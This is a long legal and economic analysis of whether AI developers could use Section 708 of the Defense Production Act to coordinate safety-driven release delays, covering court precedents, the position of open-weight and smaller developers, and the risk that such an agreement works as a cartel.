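Courts defer to the executive branch much less on what a statute means than on security judgments. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about a federal rule that made fishing companies pay for observers on their boats, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges must now decide for themselves what the law means, though they may still consider the agency's view and must respect any discretion Congress has given the agency.

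That sort of discretion is hard to find in the Act's definition of national defense. Title I lets the President require companies to perform contracts that "he deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", which makes his opinion part of the test. Section 702 only lists what national defense means. The President can therefore find that hackers may use a model against hospitals, but a judge decides whether keeping the model from hackers is "critical infrastructure protection".

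An agency's interpretation is more persuasive if the agency has held it for a long time. The government has almost no such history of applying the Act to AI. Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. Hegseth's threat lasted a few days and weakens the case for covering safety coordination, since he treated a developer's safeguards as an obstacle to defense. Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models is more helpful, but he didn't issue it under the Act.

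The companies do have one good precedent in *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976). A jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million for late deliveries of passenger jets during the Vietnam War, but a federal appeals court overturned the award. The court read Section 707 generously, holding that the manufacturer could be excused for putting military work first even when officials had only asked informally. The case shows that a court may read the Act broadly to protect a private company that cooperated with the government. But military aircraft were obviously for national defense, and the dispute was about a contract rather than antitrust law.

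The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic* decision is encouraging for the companies in a different way. The second procurement law's definition of a supply chain risk includes the risk that someone may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that Congress was worried about hostile actors, not an American supplier with openly stated contract terms. CCIA explains that the majority examined the words' ordinary meaning and found no requirement of bad intent. A court that read the Defense Production Act this way would probably give "protection" its full ordinary meaning, whatever its sponsor had in mind in 2003.

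Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, using the same rules of interpretation and the law's history to conclude that the law covers intentional subversion by deceptive means. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling. If the full court agrees, the decision will be less useful to anyone who wants to extend a security law beyond the problem that prompted it. In any case, the majority deferred to the Pentagon about the risk but decided for itself what "manipulate" means in the definition.

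### The tariff decision

The plaintiff's lawyers would cite the Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs on most of the world. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the President "regulate" importation during an emergency. On February 20, 2026, the Court held 6–3 that the law doesn't authorize tariffs.

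The case illustrates the difference between a finding and a definition. The government argued that courts couldn't review the President's declaration of an emergency. The Court didn't need to settle that, because it concluded that the word "regulate" doesn't include the power to tax, however serious the emergency. It noted that the law's long list of powers didn't mention tariffs, and that no president had used the law to impose them in almost fifty years.

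Three of the six Justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, which holds that Congress must speak clearly to give the executive branch a power of great economic or political importance. Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, wrote that emergency statutes are no exception. The other three in the majority thought ordinary interpretation was enough. So the decision binds lower courts on tariffs, but no majority joined its discussion of the doctrine.

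Endrias and Rozenshtein slightly overstate Roberts's position when they describe him as finding no exception for emergency or national security statutes. He accepted that Congress may intend to give the President "substantial authority and flexibility" in many national security contexts, and rejected an exception for foreign affairs largely because the Constitution gives the power over tariffs to Congress alone. Congress also writes antitrust law, but an exemption from that law isn't a tax.

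A plaintiff could reasonably argue that a long pause in AI development is a major question. A pause could affect a large part of the economy, and no president has used Section 708 to hold back a dangerous technology. Several bills before Congress would also address the subject directly. A judge could easily doubt that Congress settled the matter in 2003 with a few words about infrastructure.

The companies would answer that Congress did speak clearly about the power itself. Section 708 expressly allows competitors to make agreements and gives them an antitrust defense, so a court would not have to infer either from a vague verb. Roberts contrasted the emergency law with other tariff statutes, which limit the amount and duration of tariffs and require investigations first. Section 708 looks more like those statutes because it has approvals, supervision and a five-year term, and participation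 is voluntary.

These are good answers for a 45-day release delay. They would be less convincing for an agreement to stop training indefinitely, because the more an agreement affects the economy, the more a judge will want the statute to cover it clearly.

### Courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly

An older rule may be more dangerous to the companies than the major questions doctrine. The Supreme Court has repeatedly held that courts should read exemptions from the antitrust laws narrowly. In *Group Life & Health Insurance Co. v. Royal Drug Co.* (1979), for example, the exemption covered "the business of insurance". The Court held that an insurer's agreements with pharmacies on drug prices for its policyholders fell outside the exemption, even though they helped the insurer save money.

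Royal Drug suggests that an activity must itself be part of the exempt subject, not just connected to it. Applied to AI, this would strengthen the argument that only work on the infrastructure itself counts as protecting it, and the companies would have to rely on the ordinary meaning of "protection".

The companies could also question the rule that exemptions are read narrowly, citing *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2018). There the Court refused to read exemptions from a labor law narrowly and said that they deserve a "fair reading" unless the text indicates otherwise. But the text of Section 708 does indicate otherwise, because its first subsection says that nothing in the Act creates an antitrust immunity or defense except as the section specifically provides.

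AI developers couldn't rely on a cabinet secretary's informal support for antitrust protection if their agreement fell outside the Act's definition of national defense. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had bought surplus gasoline to support its price argued that federal officials had known about the program and gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that this didn't matter, because Congress had set out a specific way to obtain immunity and the companies hadn't followed it.

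### Does the defense cover state law?

Section 708's defense applies to suits under federal antitrust law "or any similar law of any State", so participants in an approved agreement could also raise it if the attorney general of California or New York sued them under that state's antitrust statute.

The word "similar" leaves some uncertainty about which state laws the defense covers. A state could sue under a general law against unfair business practices, or under a consumer protection law if a company had misled customers about why a model was late. The companies would have a good argument that an unfair practices claim is in substance an antitrust claim if it challenges only the agreement to delay. Their argument would be much weaker if the state claimed that they had lied. The defense also doesn't bind European or other foreign competition authorities, which matters because the leading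 American developers sell their models in many countries.

### Which part is more exposed?

A court is more likely to reject the reading of "national defense" than the finding of a threat. Judges know that they aren't experts on cyberattacks, so they would probably defer to a president who cites test results as evidence of the danger. They would be less hesitant to decide what a list in a statute means. The companies would also have the burden of proof, and the rule about antitrust exemptions would count against them in a close case.

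The companies' chances in court depend on what they agreed to. They would probably win if they had agreed only to a short delay tied to specific software flaws. If they had paused because a model was deceptive, they would be asking the judge to extend the Act's definition of national defense and take away an antitrust remedy at the same time. A well-supported threat finding wouldn't help much, since the judge could accept it in full and still hold that Congress hadn't included that danger in the definition.

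## What happens to open-weight and smaller developers outside the agreement?

A release delay binds only the companies that join it, even if it would survive in court. The sponsoring official largely decides which companies those are, and that choice affects both the developers who stay outside and how much the delay protects the public.

### Who decides which companies join

Under FEMA's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Voluntary Agreements Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950* (1981), the sponsor proposes the participants and the Attorney General approves or rejects the proposal. No company has a right to join, and the rules provide no appeal for a company the sponsor leaves out. A participant can leave by giving the sponsor written notice.

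The main limit on the sponsor is in the statute, which requires all rules under Section 708 to provide that participants be "reasonably representative of the appropriate industry or segment of such industry". Another agency could write its own procedures for AI, as the Department of Energy did for nuclear fuel, but it couldn't drop this requirement.

The word "segment" gives a sponsor wide discretion over how to define the group. Six large American companies probably don't represent everyone who develops general-purpose AI models, but they might be the whole segment of developers whose models exceed the NSA's threshold for cyber capabilities. Defining the segment by that threshold would be sensible because the threshold reflects how dangerous the models are. A segment of "developers of closed models" would be harder to call appropriate, since a hacker can use open or closed models.

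Members of a badly chosen group could lose their legal defense. The requirements in FEMA's rules are part of every agreement, even one that doesn't mention them, so a plaintiff could argue that an unrepresentative group never complied. The companies could reasonably respond that officials chose the members.

Outsiders have stronger rights to observe an agreement than to join it. They may attend meetings, send written views and ask to see the records, which participants must keep for five years. Under FEMA's rules, the sponsor can deny access only to protect classified material, information that another statute keeps secret, or confidential business information. Those exceptions could cover most of an AI agreement, because the NSA's tests are classified and a company's unreleased model is a trade secret. An outsider can challenge a refusal in the federal district court in Washington, where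 officials must justify the secrecy, but winning would only get the outsider a transcript.

The Act's small-business provisions add little. Section 701 requires that small firms get the "maximum practicable opportunity" to take part as contractors and subcontractors in programs that strengthen the country's industry and technology. AI developers who agree to delay a release aren't contractors in that sense. Section 701 would also expire if Congress didn't reauthorize the Act.

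Section 708 requires the Attorney General and the FTC to study whether agreements "injure small business" or concentrate economic power, and the Attorney General must report to Congress every year. A critical report could embarrass a sponsor, but it might come months after a small developer has lost its customers.

### Who would probably be inside

Two existing groups suggest whom a sponsor would invite. The first is the Frontier Model Forum, whose *Membership* page lists six companies. The board named in its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) comes from the same six. The second group signed a one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House on September 29, 2026.

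| Company | Frontier Model Forum | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | No |
| Nvidia, xAI | No | Yes |
| Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai | No | No |

The list of signers comes from Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) lists SpaceX instead of xAI, apparently meaning the same Elon Musk business. The five companies in the last row all release open-weight models. Mistral is French and the others are Chinese.

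Microsoft and Amazon are the most surprising non-signatories, since Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the other executives agreed to the text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*). Microsoft did sign a separate set of promises, the Paris Call, in November, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). A sponsor therefore couldn't assume that the Forum's members would all accept the same agreement, or that an open-weight developer would refuse one.

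The Joint Commitment's terms wouldn't exclude open-weight developers, who could do everything the signers promised. The signers committed to internal controls that monitor what their models can do and stop them from hacking other systems, outside audits, and a board-level committee to review progress. Outsiders have more reason to worry about how the companies wrote the text. Stan reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg drafted it and sent it round before the lunch. Section 708 would improve on this by requiring the companies to develop their agreement at meetings that an official chaired and announced in advance.

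The Frontier Model Forum's entry requirements are more demanding. A member must have the resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, publish its guidelines for managing their risks, and support the Forum financially for at least three years. But the Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model generously, as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The best open-weight models are now less than a year behind the frontier, so they probably qualify. Their developers are more likely to be kept out by a lack of money, a lack of published safety practices, or politics.

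### How outsiders could be harmed

The developer of a closed model runs it on computers that the developer controls or rents, so it can let hospitals use the model before anyone else, watch for customers who are planning attacks, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it privately and keep it forever. If an agreement's standard required staged access, monitoring and recall, an open-weight developer could meet it only if it stopped releasing its models' weights.

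The standard wouldn't formally bind developers outside the agreement, but it could still affect them. A federal agency might buy only models that met it, or a state might write it into law. Banks and hospitals might require it so that their lawyers could cite it after an accident. Many small companies also build products on other developers' open-weight models, and they could lose customers if those models didn't meet the standard.

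Smaller developers already fear something like this. In August 2026, the White House briefed leading AI companies on an unpublished voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework appears to cover only closed models. Some people thought this would help open-weight developers by leaving them with fewer obstacles. Others expected customers to switch to closed models that seemed "government-approved". Both effects are plausible, and the second would presumably be stronger among cautious customers such as banks. Companies that work with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model.

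*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies, the largest developers, also hope to launch their own standards body by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. It would be patterned on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA is powerful largely because federal law requires most brokers to belong to it, and the AI body would have no such law at first. But if a Section 708 agreement adopted the body's standards, three developers of closed models would have written the terms for everyone else.

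Cost is a separate problem, and it affects small developers of closed models too. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons costs about the same whether the model has ten thousand users or a hundred million. If a full set of tests and audits cost $5 million, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05% of it on them. The same bill would take 10% of revenue at a $50 million company, which could keep that company from releasing its model.

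Some of these burdens may be justified. If publishing a model's weights would be unsafe, a standard that prevents it is working as intended. A burden is unfair when the standard requires a particular method, such as monitoring users, even though another would make the model equally safe.

### How outsiders could undo a pause

An agreement that leaves out capable developers can also fail to protect the public. How soon it fails depends on how far those developers are behind the participants, and estimates of that gap vary with what people measure.

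- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models' scores on December 3. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average gap of about four months from the research group Epoch AI. Mozilla's own estimate, based on how long a task models can complete, is 4.4 months.
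- For cyber capabilities alone, Epoch's Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer gap. The leading open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

The cyber figure is the most relevant one for the release delay that best fits the Act. With a gap of that size, a 45-day delay should be short enough to work. If the delay lasted a year, someone outside the agreement would probably publish an equally capable model about halfway through. That model would be available for anyone to download and impossible to recall. The members would keep losing customers for the remaining months, with very little benefit.

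The members may have somewhat more time than these figures suggest, because the estimates compare released models and the companies' unreleased models are further ahead. Holding a model back also delays distillation. But the estimates are averages, and a single unusually good open-weight model could arrive much sooner.

An outsider could break a pause without fully catching up to the members. If it wins enough customers while they wait, one member may decide to leave, which FEMA's rules allow with only a written notice. The others would then have little reason to stay.

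A sponsor could invite an American outsider to join, but Chinese developers would almost certainly remain outside. The government also doesn't seem ready to keep their models out by other means. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Nolan points out that the White House framework also appears not to cover the Chinese open-weight models that worry officials most. A Section 708 agreement limited to closed models wouldn't cover them either.

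### The case for a small group

Supporters of a small agreement can argue that it is much easier to verify, since officials could track training at six companies with known data centers but not at sixty. A small group can also agree faster, which matters when a model is nearly ready for release. These are good reasons to limit the number of companies in a pause, but weaker reasons to limit an agreement to share information about software flaws, because a warning helps more when more developers receive it.

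Under Section 708, a sponsor could invite many developers to join a general agreement and write a plan of action for delaying releases that applied only to those with the most dangerous models. Smaller developers would at least have helped write the general terms.

Another argument for a small group is that most smaller firms pose less risk, because they can't afford to train a model that can attack networks. But the risk depends on the model rather than the size of the company. If open-weight models are six or seven months behind on cyber, one of them should have roughly matched Mythos by November. Mythos may have been too large an advance for that average lag to apply, but a sponsor would have to check before assuming that outsiders were harmless.

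It therefore seems better to set terms by capability. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) takes this approach to legislation, arguing that outside scrutiny should increase with risk and that the government should require its own tests only for models at the true frontier. In a voluntary agreement, developers of weaker models might agree only to report serious incidents, while those with models above the NSA's threshold would also accept a delay. This would spare most small firms the expensive tests.

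The threshold should depend on what a model can do rather than how it ranks against other models. A model that can break into a hospital's network remains dangerous after a rival releases a better one. The White House framework reportedly covers only "state-of-the-art" models, and Nolan's source said that officials hadn't clearly defined the term. Under a strict reading, an open-weight model released a few months behind the leading models could escape review.

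### What an open-weight developer could promise

Open-weight developers can't control a model after they publish it, but they can do almost everything that a closed developer does beforehand. They could:

- test the model for dangerous capabilities, including after removing its safeguards, as an attacker would
- give the government access for up to 30 days before release
- let hospitals and utilities use a hosted copy to find flaws in their own systems before publishing the weights
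- withhold the weights if the model passes an agreed threshold, and offer only hosted access

The second item is the same promise that the President's June 2026 order invites developers of covered models to make, and open weights don't make it harder to keep. Testing with the safeguards removed matters more for an open-weight model, because users can retrain it. A delay before release may also do more good than it would for a closed model, because release is the developer's last chance to prevent misuse.

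The last promise is the hardest to accept because the developer would have to give up open release of its best models. As a compromise, it could withhold the weights only until operators had installed the fixes. That would work for known software flaws, but not for a model that helps people make pathogens, because there is no quick fix for those.

To learn what open-weight developers could accept, a sponsor would have to ask them. The sponsor might start with the Open Secure AI Alliance, which technology companies formed in July to promote safety and security (SiliconANGLE, *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance*, 2026).

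### Does leaving out capable developers weaken the national defense claim?

Leaving out open-weight and smaller developers makes little difference to whether an agreement fits the definition. The agreement only has to help national defense, and keeping one dangerous model away from hackers can do that even if another developer does nothing. Past agreements didn't have to solve a whole problem either.

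The sponsor's certification that the agreement is necessary is more vulnerable, because it becomes hard to believe once hackers can download a model as capable as the one the members are holding back. Further delay might even make hospitals less safe by denying their defenders the better model.

The Attorney General's test, however, is a reason to prefer a small group, because an agreement that restrains fewer competitors usually does less harm to competition. But a group too small to protect anyone doesn't achieve the agreement's purpose and may not be representative. The sponsor can best satisfy all these requirements by inviting every American developer whose model, open or closed, passes the threshold, and applying the delay to no one else.

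The agreement should also cover the case where an outsider catches up. It could end a delay automatically once anyone can download a comparable model, and officials could end it sooner. If the members kept waiting after that, they would need to explain what purpose the delay still served.

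## Could a safety agreement work as a cartel?

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to restrict sales or keep prices up. A coordinated pause in AI development has much the same form, even if its members sincerely want to prevent a disaster. The pause could still be profitable for them after it no longer protects the public. Many people in Washington noticed the resemblance to a cartel in September 2026, when AI companies asked for permission to slow down together.

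### What the companies asked for

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI progresses. He acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. According to the Associated Press, he wrote that the government wouldn't need to take part in the companies' discussions but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

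Law360 describes a larger request to Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for conversations might let engineers share findings about a dangerous model, while a broad exemption would also protect any limits the companies then agreed on. Critics have mostly responded to the broad request.

Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense policy bill earlier in the year. No exemption had become law when the companies made their request.

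### How officials replied

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, gave the first public sign of the administration's view on September 15. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes him as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together. He thought the regulations would be barriers to entry that "insulate their incumbency from challenge". Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the companies' sincerity.

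Ferguson was giving his personal opinion, and he noted that the President sets AI policy. But his point about combining a cartel with barriers to entry is economically sound. A cartel tends to lose customers if new companies can enter the market, and companies protected from new entrants may still compete hard with each other. Customers are most at risk when the same companies are protected from new entrants and also agree not to compete with each other.

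In October, according to Law360's headline, the administration described the request as "moat-digging", business slang for creating barriers that protect a company's market from competitors. In September, President Trump had asked why the industry's leaders wanted regulation that, if strongly implemented, would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". The two complaints are hard to reconcile, because rules that bankrupted the leading companies would not protect them from competitors.

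People outside the administration shared the distrust. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption to collaborate. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, dismissed the safety commitment that AI executives signed at the White House on September 29. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), she calls self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and asks Congress to help regulate AI.

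Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, reports that an FTC investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic came to light a day after the commitment was signed. The investigation concerned harm to consumers rather than collusion, so it gives little indication of how the agency would treat a safety agreement.

### Critics and antitrust experts

The companies' motives are easy to question. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and talking about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

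Whether a slowdown would favor the leader depends on its terms. If every company agreed to improve its models at the same slower rate, the leader would keep its lead for longer. A release delay for models above a danger threshold would instead hold back the leader first, giving the others time to catch up. Officials should therefore be more suspicious of an agreed rate of improvement than of a short release delay.

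Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Writing in the Washington Monthly, they instead propose a structure for AI safety talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington". They evidently accept that the companies have safety issues to discuss, but object to exempting those discussions from antitrust law. Their low opinion of the current leadership also raises a problem for Section 708, which relies on that leadership to supervise the companies.

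Antitrust experts mostly took a milder view in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey, published on November 17. The Chamber asked them about a coordinated slowdown and offered two possible answers. One was that existing law can already separate genuine safety cooperation from a "naked" restraint, which only limits competition. The other was that the companies need an exemption or guidance.

Most respondents preferred guidance from the antitrust agencies to an exemption. One reason was that agencies can change or withdraw guidance when the technology changes, whereas Congress might leave a bad exemption in place for years. One respondent warned that industries have a long history of setting "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". At least one was willing to consider an exemption, arguing that explicit coordination without an exemption or guidance would be a "slippery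 slope".

The Chamber reports opinions in words such as "most" and "several", so its survey is only a rough guide to what antitrust experts think. The respondents may get some of the guidance they want. Felstead reports that the Justice Department and the FTC have opened a joint public inquiry into guidelines on collaboration among competitors, and that several commenters asked the agencies to protect safety work by AI developers.

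### What the dispute means for Section 708

Neither Hawley nor Ferguson could veto a Section 708 agreement, since the Attorney General has to consult the FTC's chairman but doesn't need his consent. The President's opinion matters far more, because only the executive branch can start the process. The companies can't get an agreement as long as the White House thinks they are trying to shut out competitors.

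That could change quickly. Trump dismissed the calls for regulation in mid-September, and about two weeks later the companies signed their safety commitment at the White House. A president who wanted to approve a safety agreement could also truthfully say that it differed from the exemption the companies had requested. Amodei described discussions that the government didn't need to join, whereas Section 708 requires officials to chair the drafting meetings, approve each plan and supervise what the companies do.

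Because the government must act first, competitors can't give themselves the defense, which provides some protection against a cartel. That protection is weaker if the companies have friends in the White House. The government's role also gives officials leverage over the companies, because they can end an agreement at any time. A developer that had delayed its best model in reliance on a government promise might hesitate to criticize the government. Judge Lin's finding that the Trump administration punished Anthropic for its criticism makes that worry plausible.

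Companies also take a risk by discussing an exemption among themselves. The four consumers who sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI treat the waiver request as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. Their complaint cites no internal documents. Stan quotes its claim that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' responses as acceptance. OpenAI's policy chief then said that the company's joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier.

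The plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking the government for an exemption. But a joint campaign for a Section 708 agreement would require the companies to discuss the terms they wanted, and the section's defense wouldn't cover any discussions held before the government began the process. Each company would be safer approaching the government separately and leaving officials to decide whether to bring the companies together.

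### How an agreement could hurt customers

A release delay reduces output because customers can't buy the new model yet. It can also keep older models expensive, since developers often have to lower a model's price when a rival releases something better. The plaintiffs in the consumers' lawsuit make a similar argument about quality, saying that a slowdown makes their paid subscriptions less valuable because they would get fewer improvements for the same money.

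The damage to innovation could be larger. Companies spend heavily on research partly because they fear a rival will make the next advance first. If they all agree on a rate of progress, a company gains less from an extra research team and might decide not to fund one, and customers would not know what inventions they had lost as a result.

In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler over technology that cleans diesel exhaust. The companies had been holding legitimate technical meetings, but they also reached an understanding that they wouldn't compete to clean exhaust better than the law required. This was collusion even though they didn't fix car prices. The case is a warning for AI developers because the engineers were discussing a real public problem, and the collusion made it worse.

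Amodei writes that pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is a sensible goal, since a company that expects to lose its market by being careful may decide not to be careful. But a cartel member also wants to compete less without losing customers to the others, so the phrase fits either motive. However, Amodei doesn't want companies to stop training models, and he says the extra time must go into making the models safer.

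Coordinating a delay also requires competitors to share information they normally keep secret. Suppose a developer learns in January that none of its rivals may release a comparable model before March. It then knows it can get through February without cutting its prices or offering a free trial. Sharing release dates would therefore weaken price competition even if the companies never discussed prices.

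Finally, cooperation on safety could make it easier to collude about other things. Cartels often collapse because members cheat and the others can't tell. A pause needs regular meetings, inspections and some penalty for breaking the agreement, and these would also let a cartel detect and deter cheating. Companies that had learned to trust each other's reports about training runs could use the same contacts to agree on engineers' pay or on what to offer for cloud computing. There is no evidence that AI developers have done this. The risk is probably greatest when senior executives negotiate about safety, because they also decide on prices and hiring.

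### An illustration with four companies

A simple economic model shows how an agreement could affect prices. The numbers are invented for illustration and aren't estimates for the AI industry.

Suppose that four identical companies sell access to similar AI models. The price is P = 100 − Q, where Q is the total number of units they sell, and each unit costs 20 to supply. In the Cournot model, each company chooses how much to sell while taking its rivals' output as given. This fits AI reasonably well because developers have to reserve much of their computing power in advance.

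If a company's rivals sell R units between them, the company earns (80 − R − q) × q by selling q units. It earns the most when q = (80 − R) / 2. With four identical companies, R is 3q, which gives q = 16. Together they sell 64 units at a price of 36.

Now suppose they agree to maximize their combined profit, (80 − Q) × Q. They earn the most by producing 40 units in total, or 10 each, and the price rises to 60. If an outsider with the same costs then enters and the members stick to 40, the outsider's most profitable output is (80 − 40) / 2, or 20 units. Total output rises to 60 and the price drops to 40.

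| Situation | Total output | Price | Profit of each member | Customers' benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies compete | 64 | 36 | 256 | 2,048 |
| They agree on 40 units | 40 | 60 | 400 | 800 |
| An outsider adds 20 units | 60 | 40 | 200 | 1,800 |

The last column measures how much more customers were willing to pay than they paid. When the four companies collude, customers lose 1,248. The companies gain 576 of this, and no one gains the remaining 672, because some customers who would have paid more than a unit costs to produce no longer buy it.

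Each member also has a strong reason to cheat. If one of them secretly sold 25 units while the others kept to 10, the price would be 45 and the cheater would earn 625 instead of 400. This makes ordinary cartels fragile. A safety agreement with good inspections would remove much of that fragility, so it could be a more durable cartel than one the companies organized in secret.

The outsider reverses most of the price increase and earns 400, twice as much as each member. So if capable developers stay outside the agreement, it would harm customers much less. But those developers would also undo most of the restriction, which would be harmful if the restriction was keeping people safe. Whether or not it was, the members would have a reason to want the outsider gone. Ferguson's worry about barriers to entry matters because a rule that kept the outsider from selling would raise the price back to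 60.

### Harm to people who aren't customers

The model's most important omission is harm to third parties, which is the main reason for wanting a pause. Felstead writes that the risks of frontier AI are "borne largely by people who are not parties to any transaction". For example, an AI-enabled cyberattack can harm a hospital patient who never bought access to an AI system. The attacker's subscription fee doesn't reflect that harm, so competing companies sell too much of whatever makes such attacks possible.

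Suppose each unit sold in the illustration does an average of h in harm to people outside the market. Reducing output from 64 to 40 still wastes 672, but it also prevents 24 × h of harm, so the public as a whole gains from the agreement if h is more than 28. If h is 40, the ideal output is 40 units, which is also what a profit-maximizing cartel would choose.

The same agreement could therefore be a harmful cartel or a good safety policy, depending on how dangerous the product is. Each member earns 400 whether h is zero or 40, so officials can't tell which it is from the members' willingness to sign. The members' sincerity doesn't settle the question either, because an executive can honestly believe that AI is very dangerous and be wrong, or be right and still benefit from the higher price.

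Under *Professional Engineers*, judges can't compare those two quantities in an ordinary antitrust case. Section 708 allows the government to approve the agreement anyway, but it doesn't clearly make anyone responsible for the comparison. The Attorney General only has to look for less restrictive alternatives. A careful sponsor would still make at least a rough comparison and give the result to the Attorney General.

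Treating harm as a fixed amount per unit is crude, because most uses of a model harm nobody, while one person could do enormous damage with a dangerous one. This favors restricting only the dangerous capability and leaving everything else on sale. A 45-day delay for a new model that can attack networks would come close to that. Customers could keep using the older models, and the companies could keep competing on the prices of those models, so the loss should be much smaller than in the illustration.

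The model also leaves out research, differences between the companies and changes over time. Including research could make the agreement look worse if the agreement weakened the companies' reasons to invest, or better if they used the time it gave them for safety work that competition had crowded out.

### Would the Act's safeguards work?

Section 708 has several useful protections against abuse. The companies have to draft their agreement in front of officials from the Justice Department and the FTC, with a full transcript, so discussing prices there would be very risky for an executive. But officials can't listen to every phone call, and executives who meet regularly for a good reason have many chances to talk privately.

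Officials would also struggle to recognize some kinds of collusion. An antitrust lawyer can recognize price fixing but may not know whether a model needs another month of testing. The companies know much more than the government about their own models, and they all benefit if officials set the threshold too low. The sponsor would need advice from experts who can check the companies' claims, such as those at the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing center.

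Records mostly help after a violation has happened. The Attorney General and the FTC can search the companies' documents for signs that the companies went beyond the plan, which should deter anyone who expects a serious investigation. The records would be less useful to customers because officials could keep many of them secret.

The Attorney General's power to change or end an agreement is probably the most useful protection, since it doesn't require a trial or proof of bad intent. But after an agreement ended, the companies would still know what they had learned about each other's plans. An Attorney General might also be reluctant to end an agreement that the President had promoted.

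The five-year limit is much weaker. It may suit a consortium that builds nuclear fuel plants, but a delay that made sense for one generation of AI models might be pointless for the next.

The exception for companies that act for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws would work against a company that used safety as a cover for price fixing and left written evidence of it. It would be less effective against companies with mixed motives, which are more likely. The consumers suing the AI companies don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, according to Stan, and would have a hard time proving it if they did.

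Plaintiffs may do better with the rule that the defense covers only actions within the approved agreement or plan, because they wouldn't need to prove what an executive was thinking. If the plan allowed the companies to delay one model and they also agreed to keep a subscription at $20 a month, the price agreement would have no protection, and a court would probably condemn it per se. The rule's value depends on how precisely officials write the plan. A plan that let the companies take "appropriate steps to manage the pace of development" would protect far too much.

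### Terms that would make collusion harder

Felstead, who wants more room for safety cooperation, also thinks that any special mechanism needs conditions to stop it from "becoming cover for ordinary collusion". A sponsor could write several into a plan for delaying releases:

- Participants may not discuss prices, customers, pay, hiring or cloud contracts, and employees responsible for those subjects may not attend the meetings.
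- Each company sends its test results and release plans to the sponsoring official, who tells the others only when a delay starts and ends.
- Every delay ends automatically after a fixed period, such as 45 days, unless officials approve a new plan.
- The companies remain free to sell their existing models at any price and to continue their research.
- Outside evaluators check whether each company is complying and report to the government, not to its rivals.

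The ban on discussing prices is the easiest to justify because it doesn't reduce safety. Sending information through an official is more burdensome, but it deals with a problem the ban can't solve, since release dates are useful to competitors even if nobody mentions prices. When a delay began, the companies would still learn that at least one of them had a dangerous model. They wouldn't have to learn whose it was unless they needed the details to protect their own systems.

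Automatic end dates are useful because they make the companies show why hospitals or utilities need more time. Without them, someone would have to persuade the Attorney General to stop a delay that the companies and the sponsor may all prefer to continue. But they might also end a delay while a model is still dangerous. Officials could reduce that risk by starting work on an extension well before the deadline, since Section 708's approvals are slow.

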